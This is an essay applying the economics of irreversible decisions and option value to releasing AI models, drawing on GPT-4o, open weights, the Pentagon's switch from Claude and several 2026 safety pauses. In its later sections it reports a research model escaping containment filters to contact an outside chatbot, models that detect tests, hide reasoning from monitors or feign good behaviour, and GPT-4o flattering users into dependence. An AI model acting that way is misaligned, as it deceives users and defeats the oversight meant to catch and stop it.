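While a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor its use, block customers, update its safeguards or shut it down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). OpenAI used some of these powers in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model flatter users, reinforce their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

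OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI found it harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. By 13 August OpenAI had restored the old model for all paying users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 percent described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came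 from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such feelings were among all users.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), so far fewer people stood to lose from the withdrawal, but they could not reverse it themselves. A few days later, OpenAI also stopped offering software developers the continuously updated version of GPT-4o, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The newest fixed version they could still use dated from November 2024. Developers had no way to restore the later version themselves, though OpenAI presumably could.

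A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a model that harmed its users by making them dependent would also be among the hardest to withdraw.

### Irreversible harm from a reversible decision

OpenAI could withdraw its April update, but it could not undo the advice the model had already given. Someone who quit a job with the model's encouragement might not get the job back. With 500 million users, even a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm to each user would mean about 500 people harmed.

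The dam example can include this kind of harm. Suppose removing the dam is free, but in the bad case it kills fish worth 3 before anyone knows to remove it. Building now is then worth 4.5 on average (the earlier 6 for a dam with free removal, minus half of 3), while waiting for the news is worth 5. So the government should wait, even though it could remove the dam for free. Building now is better only if the cost of removal and the harm that removal can't repair total less than 2.

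An irreversible decision can also be harmless. A developer that publishes a small translation model cannot recall it, but will probably have no reason to.

### Publishing the weights

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall all the copies. Websites that host models can delete theirs, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find the weights elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it.

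People can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of published text models, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers can lower the potential loss from publishing the weights by removing harmful material from the training data, but this doesn't make the decision to publish reversible.

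*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are published. Staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models itself, helped write the framework, so the point doesn't come only from companies that profit from keeping their models closed. Krutilla's argument about wilderness had the same form, since a society that preserves a canyon can still dam it later. A developer can keep the choice open by offering a hosted service first, though users then go without some of the benefits of publication.

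The benefits of publishing a model are also hard to revoke. Researchers can study a published model's internal workings, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Neither has to worry that the developer will withdraw the model, the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

The harm added by publishing a model depends on what people can already download. If a similar model is already online, withholding another one prevents little harm. Bengio and colleagues call the added danger "marginal risk" and warn that small increases can add up. If every developer compares its model only with the last one published, the total risk can grow a great deal without anyone approving a large increase.

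### Spreading the methods

Developers also learn from each other how to prepare data, train models and make them safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, techniques pass in both directions between companies that publish their model weights and companies that don't. The spread of this knowledge is even harder to undo than the publication of a model, because researchers still know the techniques after the files are deleted.

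Knowing how to train a leading model is less immediately useful than having its weights. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model straight away, but training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars. While training stays this expensive, few organisations can use the knowledge, and governments could still regulate those few. If the cost falls, methods that have already spread will become more dangerous, even if nobody publishes anything new.

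### Building institutions around a model

In March 2026 the US Defense Department barred Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, after a dispute over limits on its military use. The department allowed six months to phase it out. Installing a different model takes minutes, but the hardest part is rewiring everything built around the old one, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

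Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes early difficulties in replacing Claude. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to doing tasks by hand in Excel, while others delayed the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, because Maven relied on workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool.

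The department apparently completed the change in about seven months, much faster than some insiders had expected. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had caused no operational problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Both men had reasons to play down the difficulty, since Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven.

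However, the department replaced Claude with other AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and xAI. This is good evidence that a large organisation can stop depending on one supplier, but not that it can stop depending on AI. Sankar said planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. If the department gives those 50 people other work, it can't return to the old method without finding and training replacements. The people who stay may also lose skills. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

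An organisation can keep this cost down while it adopts AI by paying for a second supplier, or for staff who can still do the work by hand. Like paying to reserve the dam site, this keeps an option open. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and said it now wanted several.

### Are most releases ordinary product decisions?

People who build AI products could object that most releases resemble the GPT-4o update more than the publication of weights. Companies change their hosted models often, and some faults appear only when many people use a model. OpenAI took this as one lesson of the episode, writing that "real-world use helps us spot problems" and that it would keep moving quickly to fix them. On this view, a long wait before each release gives up benefits to avoid mistakes that a company could correct within a week.

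This is a strong argument when the company controls the model, can spot a fault quickly and has a replacement ready, as OpenAI did in April. It also requires that little lasting harm occurs before the model is replaced. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of that harm. A hosted model that helped someone build a weapon could do irreversible damage before its developer noticed and restored the previous version.

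The objection is also weaker for harms that develop slowly. OpenAI noticed the flattery within a weekend, but emotional dependence can take months to form. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count. A long series of updates, each easy to reverse, can leave people dependent on the service, and undoing the latest update wouldn't end that dependence.

Irreversible releases need to be considered separately, even if most releases are reversible. A company might update its hosted model a hundred times and publish its weights once. The updates may need little delay, but their safety record is no evidence that the company could undo publishing the weights.

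### When the loss is total

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also describe a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. Either outcome could result from the earlier steps without anyone choosing it, so those steps are the decisions to assess.

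Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control, is the extreme case of irreversibility because it also ends people's chance to learn from the mistake and use what they learned. After building one bad dam, a government can do better on the next river. Suppose there are ten more rivers, each worth 5 to a government that waits for news. If a disaster ended all later decisions, the government would lose those 50 as well, and the loss in the bad case would rise from 8 to 58.

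Quasi-option value stays limited even when the possible loss is enormous, because min{pG, (1 − p)L} can never exceed pG, the expected gain from the good case. For the dam, it rises from 4 to 5 as the loss grows from 8 to 10, and then stays at 5. If the loss were 1,000, building now would be worth −494, and an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would already reject it. The quasi-option value of 5 doesn't strengthen the case against building. It measures what the government would give up by banning the dam forever instead of waiting to find out whether it was safe. For a technology that might cause a total loss, quasi-option value is likewise a reason to keep the option to deploy it later.

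Quasi-option value changes the decision when the feared loss is serious but not large enough to make the expected value of acting now negative. Suppose the dam has a 99 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The expected value of building now is positive if the loss from a disaster would be less than 1,090, but waiting for a perfect report is better if that loss would be more than 100. Between those figures, an analyst who ignored the value of learning more would approve a dam that the government should postpone. For someone who thinks the loss from an AI disaster would exceed the equivalent of the upper figure, expected value alone is enough reason to oppose immediate deployment.

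Treating extinction as an infinite loss makes the calculation useless. Any action with the slightest chance of causing extinction then has an infinitely bad expected value, and so does waiting if it carries any such chance.

When the possible loss is very large, the option to deploy later also has value only if waiting brings very reliable information. For the original dam, waiting was worthwhile if the study could detect more than one bad river in four. If the bad case meant a loss of 1,000, again at even odds, the study would have to detect more than 99 in 100. With a less reliable study, the government should refuse to build even after a clean report, so the option to build later would be worth nothing.

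## Does waiting reveal the dangers of AI, or does using it?

A government that waits for the fish study learns about the salmon without building anything. The case for waiting has assumed throughout that people can learn this way, without acting, and Graham-Tomasi makes that assumption explicit for the standard model. If people can find out what a technology does only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting.

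### When only building brings the news

Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984) and, independently, Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions* (1984) pointed out that developing a site can itself produce information. An oil company that wants to know how much oil lies off a coast has to drill. In such cases, the value of that information is a reason to start development.

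Suppose the government can learn about the salmon only by building part of the dam and counting the fish, and that the gains and losses are proportional to how much of the dam is built. Building nothing now is worth 1, because the government would learn nothing and would later have to decide based on the average outcome. Building the whole dam now is still worth 2. But if a tenth of the dam were enough to show which case holds, the government should build a tenth and finish the dam only in the good case. That plan is worth 4.7, almost as much as the 5 from a perfect study that needs no dam.

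Freeman assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on how much development it takes to learn. Suppose, for example, that if the river is bad, the government's chance of finding out equals the share of the dam it has already built. If it builds a share x, its expected total is 1 + 5x − 4x². The best share is 62.5 percent, which gives a total of only 2.56, because the government has to build most of the dam to have a good chance of learning, and by then it has little left to save.

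Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger when only development brings information. They doubted that this was common, since biologists can study a wild plant without clearing its forest. Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions largely because one assumes that people can learn about AI's dangers without using it and the other assumes that they can't.

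### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one, such as AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, the disaster strikes at a random date, and every sector using the technology starts to suffer damage. Some of these sectors can switch back to the old technology, but the others cannot.

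Nobody knows at first whether AI will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the probability starts at 20 percent, and if the danger is real, the hazard rate is 5 percent a year. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. It falls at the same rate whether every sector uses AI or none does. They assume this for simplicity, but also consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used.

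A sector should switch when this year's gain from AI exceeds this year's expected loss from getting stuck with it. Let N and O be the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, growing at rates n and o, and let r be the discount rate. After a disaster, the yearly damage is D times N. Let μ be the current probability that the danger is real, h the hazard rate, and k the chance that the sector can't switch back. The sector should switch if

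N − O > μhk × [O/(r − o) + (D − 1)N/(r − n)]

The product μhk is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector. The expression in brackets is the loss from being trapped, which consists of the forgone future output of the old technology plus the net loss from continuing to use AI. If every sector could switch back, k would be zero, and each should adopt AI as soon as it was more productive than the old technology. The planner in this model is risk neutral, so all the caution comes from irreversibility.

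More sectors pass the test as the danger looks less likely and AI's advantage over the old technology grows, so adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors that risk the least damage. In the example, half of the sectors using AI would be unable to stop using it after a disaster, damage ranges from one to five times output, and the old technology grows at 2 percent a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

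Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows with AI's capabilities, so a fast-growing technology would do far more harm to a sector that could not abandon it. The other is that when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. With a discount rate of 4 percent, r − n is 1.4 percent in the slower case and 0.2 percent in the faster one. Dividing a year's net loss by these rates multiplies it by 71 in the slower case and 500 in the faster one.

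This result is fragile because it depends on such a small difference. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the same formula reverses the order, giving full adoption after about 36 years if AI grows at 2.6 percent and about 32 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. The long waits also depend partly on the assumption that AI starts out no more productive than the technology it replaces. If it started out 30 percent more productive, the least dangerous sectors should adopt it immediately, but the most dangerous should still wait about 33 years at the slower growth rate and the original discount rate.

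The result also requires damage that grows with productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their online appendix that if the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth should speed up adoption. They think many of the feared harms from AI grow with its capabilities, since a system that writes better can produce more effective disinformation. This seems right for deliberate misuse, but it is less obvious for a harm such as weaker learning in schools, which a more capable tutor might reduce.

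Companies would adopt AI sooner than is optimal in the model, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman note that pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A regulator could correct this by taxing each sector's use of AI according to the damage its firms ignore. If that requires too much information, the regulator could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date.

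### Learning that comes from use

Acemoglu and Lensman mention that early adoption might help people learn about AI's dangers, but leave the question for later work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a draft published in a journal in 2025, shows that the best rate of adoption depends heavily on whether it does. In Gans's model, AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption in each of two periods. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. A planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI in the first period, and values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

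If AI is harmful, let s be the probability that the planner finds out before the second period. When adoption is irreversible, she can't reduce it below x, but she can stop it from spreading further. If she finds no sign of harm, she extends AI to the whole economy. Her expected total is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × s(1 − x)

The first term is the value of the same plan if nobody ever detected harm. The second is the gain from learning. It contains the net damage a warning would prevent, the probability that there is damage to prevent, and the probability of getting the warning. It also contains 1 − x, the share of the economy not yet committed, because a warning can help only that share.

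Gans assumes that the probability of detecting a harm, s, equals the level of AI use, x, so wider use makes a harm more likely to surface. The gain from learning is then proportional to x(1 − x). It is zero when nobody uses AI, because there is nothing to learn from, and also when everyone does, because there is nothing left to protect. If learning comes from waiting or from laboratory work instead, s is a fixed probability λ, and the gain is proportional to λ(1 − x), which is largest when nobody has adopted AI yet.

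If adoption is reversible, a warning lets the planner withdraw AI everywhere, so the factor 1 − x disappears. With learning by doing, the gain is then largest at full adoption. With learning by waiting, the gain is the same whatever the planner does in the first period, so she can ignore it when choosing x.

The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period when the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Learning by waiting has a detection probability of 0.5. In the last column, the laboratory detects half of harmful technologies, and use reveals each of the others with a probability equal to the share adopted.

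| Chance of harm | Reversible? | No learning | Learning by waiting | Learning by doing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 100% | 0% | 59% | 19% |
| 35% | No | 0% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| 30% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35% | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without learning, the planner adopts AI everywhere if the chance of harm is below one-third and nowhere if it is above. At 30 percent, learning by doing makes her more careful if she can't reverse adoption, because she wants to keep part of the economy out of danger until she knows more. At 35 percent, she would otherwise never adopt AI, but learning by doing gives her a reason to try it, despite a small expected loss in the first period. Irreversible adoption stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm passes about 37.5 percent.

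Based on the expected totals, a planner who can reverse adoption should adopt AI everywhere as long as the chance of harm is below about 49 percent. The January 2024 draft has a sign error in its formula for this case, which should read (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). With the error, the limit would be 90 percent. The draft's formula for the irreversible case gives 42 percent because it wrongly omits the option of never adopting, which always yields zero.

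Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of the paper, says that when people can assess harms only in the real world, the precautionary argument "is turned on its head". This is a fair summary for reversible adoption, but when adoption is irreversible, the optimist still holds back 41 percent of the economy.

Even when using AI teaches something about its dangers, it may be a worse way to learn than waiting. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the best irreversible plan is worth 0.28 with learning by doing and 0.36 with learning by waiting. A laboratory would need to detect only about 35 percent of harmful technologies to match learning from use. When both are available, the best share to deploy early falls from 59 to 19 percent.

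Gans also considers spending to limit the damage, such as on cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs, which can matter more than learning. If such spending cut the damage from 3 to 2, the planner who faced a 35 percent chance of harm and could not reverse adoption would adopt AI in 98 percent of the economy instead of 46 percent. He suggests funding alternative AI designs too, because a regulator who discovers a harm late may find that nobody has developed a safer one.

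### Trying AI on a few people first

Gans's assumption that s equals x is strong, because it means that a trial covering 1 percent of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of revealing a harm. Many harms would show up in a much smaller trial than this assumption implies. Suppose that adoption by 5 percent of the economy were certain to reveal any harm. With a 30 percent chance of harm and no way to reverse adoption, the planner should then adopt AI in exactly 5 percent of the economy. Her plan would be worth 0.61, more than twice as much as before. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for general readers, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development.

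*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds its model around experiments in which a developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who believes the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn." In the model, early testers add more to the chance of learning something than later ones do. For example, if 10 million users were certain to reveal the harm and the chance rose with the square root of the number of users, 1 million users would have a 32 percent chance of revealing it, and 100,000 would have a 10 percent chance.

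If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator should allow the system to go to everyone at once, because it can still withdraw the system later. If they don't, the regulator should allow a limited test, which may show that the system is safer than people feared. The size of the test should depend on how much the results would improve the later decision, compared with the harm the test is expected to do.

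Without regulation, the developer would test on too many people and release too readily, because it counts only its own share of the harm and is more optimistic than everyone else. Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't solve this, because a developer that expects no harm doesn't expect to pay anything. The regulator could set a tax that corrects for each developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule works better. The regulator first limits the number of test users, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. This doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes.

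One model treats irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. Testing then has no purpose, and the regulator should only compare expected benefits with expected harm. This conclusion goes too far when a release is irreversible only for the people who have received it. A trial in ten schools may permanently change those ten, but its results can still protect the others. The conclusion fits published model weights better, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Even then, the developer could first test the model as a hosted service.

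In April 2026, Anthropic announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as a test before wider deployment. But if the developer selects trustworthy users for such a test, their experience will provide little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) also treats a trial as the middle option. It models a single company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying brings benefits immediately, but the company can't recover the cost, and a system installed today may benefit only partly from later improvements. A pilot costs less and builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable. It is better than waiting if the expected gain in that value exceeds the pilot's cost.

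In one of Tewari's examples, the company expects AI to improve by 80 percent. If a system installed now would capture a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098. If it would capture four-fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Faster progress can therefore make the company more willing to run a pilot but less willing to deploy. The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

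In Tewari's pilot, the company learns how to use AI, not whether AI is harmful, so the model doesn't directly support safety trials. But the same comparison also applies to them. In the dam example, suppose a trial fish ladder costs 1 and raises the study's detection probability from 0.25 to 0.75. Each increase of 0.25 is worth 1, so the trial adds 2 to the value of waiting. The government should pay for the trial because waiting with it is worth 3 after its cost, compared with 2 for either waiting without it or building now.

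### Which dangers appear in the laboratory?

Learning by waiting best suits dangers that a small team can look for directly. Before the public has access, testers can check whether a model helps a novice with the steps of making a weapon, or whether it can break into a practice network. Public use would be a poor way to learn about these dangers, because the first clear sign might be an attack. Gans says laboratory learning works when real-world conditions resemble those in the test. He gives drugs, medical treatments and building codes as areas where regulators already screen products in advance, and AI used in those areas could go through the same checks.

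Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to run these tests. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner becomes more confident with every year that passes without a disaster. If a danger can arise only from widespread use, disaster-free years with little use are weak evidence of safety. One hospital or country can sometimes learn by waiting because others have used AI first, but the world as a whole can't.

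Laboratory tests are much weaker when the harm depends on how people adapt. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may look innocuous at first but change behaviour once it is in general use. He also gives the example of schools, where AI could discourage students by making it harder to assess them, but could later give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short test might find only the early harm and lead a regulator to block something useful.

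Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, but of irreversibility. They suggest that once secondary schools widely use language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even after it is clear that they harm learning. If both papers are right, AI in schools combines learning by doing with irreversible adoption, so neither a complete ban nor immediate use everywhere is likely to be best. A trial in some schools, with similar schools left out for comparison, could show how AI affects students' learning over several years.

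A trial in a few schools could not show how employers would treat qualifications if every student used AI. Some dangers might also appear only when use is widespread, such as mass unemployment, a general loss of trust in written and recorded evidence, and failures caused by many AI systems reacting to one another. If people can still reverse course at that point, learning by doing may justify going ahead. If they can't, the knowledge will come too late to use, and the decision depends on an ordinary comparison of expected benefits and harms.

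A trial's results can also go out of date, because they may not apply to newer, more capable models. By the end of a three-year trial, the schools might be choosing among models that nobody has tested. Trials are more useful when they measure something likely to persist, such as whether students who get help with every essay still learn to write without it.

The argument for learning by doing is weakest for loss of control. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the planner in his model always survives the first period and can act on what she has learned. Even then, the chance to learn can justify only a limited amount of expected damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, irreversible adoption is never worthwhile in the model if the expected damage is more than about 1.2 times the benefit, however large the possible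 damage is. If the first clear evidence of harm were a permanent loss of control, nobody could use that evidence to stop the technology from spreading, so learning by doing would add nothing to the case for adoption.

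## How much has been learned about AI risk in time to change a decision?

News about a danger adds to the value of waiting only if it arrives before the irreversible step, could change the choice, and leads the people in charge to act. In the dam example, a delay is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25 percent chance of exposing a bad river, assuming the government heeds every warning. If a study would identify 60 percent of bad rivers in time but the government would override six warnings in ten, waiting would prevent only 24 percent of bad dams, so the government should build now.

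Nobody can work out the matching figures for AI, because the threshold depends on the gains and losses from each system, and the public record leaves out dangers that developers missed or did not disclose. But events in 2026 show when some warnings arrived and how two leading developers responded.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to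 Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic's "eventual goal" of letting users safely deploy models of this class at scale. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one of these models, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a different model, while trusted partners can use a version with some of these safeguards lifted.

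The original warning met all three conditions. Anthropic knew about the danger before the general release, and that knowledge changed who could use the model and when. The nine-week wait gave software makers time to repair their products, which makes a later release safer even if the developer learns nothing in between. If Anthropic would have released Fable 5 in June whatever its partners reported, the wait had only postponement value. It had quasi-option value only if the reports could have led Anthropic to delay the release further or choose different safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell which was the case, because they saw only the release.

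### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described one of several warnings the company had that summer. OpenAI had trained a model to work on long tasks, and limited use by staff revealed kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

Learning about AI risk in the laboratory can itself create risk outside it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that some safety tests in 2026 caused incidents outside the laboratory. After one in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

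OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for these steps. On 7 August, the company decided that a coming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, so it had acted on preliminary evidence more than three weeks before it was confident. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

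On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff were supposed to pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The warning came quickly, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

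OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run that had produced the breach and planned a new one. On 18 November it described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without live internet access, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a safety review before staff use a model and another before the public does. OpenAI did not claim that its barriers were impossible to breach.

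During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." This is the clearest of OpenAI's cases because the concern arose before release and the company held the model back.

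These decisions changed the timing of a release or the safeguards around it, but none ended the development of more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both companies were taking precautions but that "neither is stopping." A critic could conclude that no warning would have stopped them, though the record doesn't prove this, since OpenAI did give up one training run and the faults it found may have been fixable. Still, waiting is valuable in the dam example because the government will abandon a bad dam. A developer that always goes ahead after making repairs benefits from a warning only if the fault can be repaired.

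### Whether the evidence can keep up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems become more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it is also risky.

This can be treated as a race between the evidence and the irreversible step. Suppose each has a constant hazard rate, a for the evidence and c for the step, and neither affects the other. The chance that the evidence comes first is then

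a/(a + c)

If the evidence takes six years on average and the irreversible step comes after two, the chance that the evidence arrives first is one in four, which is just too low to justify waiting in the dam example. Doubling the speed of research would raise the chance to 40 percent, and so would halving the speed at which people approach the step. A government that finds it too costly to slow deployment could therefore fund research instead, if money can speed it up.

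Some safety research has moved faster than planned. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company had only "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027, but *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it completed the work on 6 October. The problem was well defined and had a clear measure of success, so it is a poor guide to how quickly researchers will solve vaguer ones.

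Progress on understanding how models work has been harder to schedule. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and its main long-term aim was to understand this fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change that a team at Google DeepMind had made a year earlier.

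The change makes sense if the important decisions are close, because a partial answer next year would then be more useful than a complete one in ten years. It also weakens one argument for a short pause, that it would give researchers time to fully understand these systems. Two of the leading teams have turned to other work, so full understanding will probably take much longer than 18 months.

Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this source of evidence is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Some of the new interpretability work is meant to make up for this loss, so not all of it adds to what developers can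 detect.

Researchers at AI companies openly say that much remains unsolved. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says "we do not yet have a plan" for making superintelligent AI safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. Both work for companies that profit from AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate this problem, though some critics suspect the companies of warning in public while lobbying against regulation.

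### When waiting brings little or false knowledge

Some dangers may give no clear warning before they cause a disaster. A model that intended to evade control would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that models' written reasoning doesn't always reveal their aims, although OpenAI says it designs its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning. The probability of detection may therefore be lowest for the most dangerous models, and a good average record of detecting ordinary faults would not reveal this.

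New models can also make old findings obsolete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes rigorous safety arguments harder than in aviation or nuclear power. Suppose researchers make ten useful findings about each generation of models, and half of their existing findings stop applying when the next generation arrives. They will have 10 valid findings for the first generation, 15 for the second, and never more than 20. If developers stayed with one generation, the researchers would have 30 after three rounds of work.

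A company that postpones a release while training more capable models may therefore learn less than it expects about the models it eventually releases. Pausing the training lets the findings accumulate. OpenAI did something like this in August when it held back its largest run and studied smaller ones, though a small run may not show how the large one will behave. The best time for a long pause might be after a dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it, particularly if the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right to expect a burst of safety progress then.

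More research can even move beliefs away from the truth. In 2008 three climate researchers called this "negative learning" and gave the ozone layer as an example. In the early 1980s, revised chemical models led scientists to lower their forecasts of ozone loss from CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. The three researchers also simulated such errors in climate policy and found that they could lead to bad decisions and large losses.

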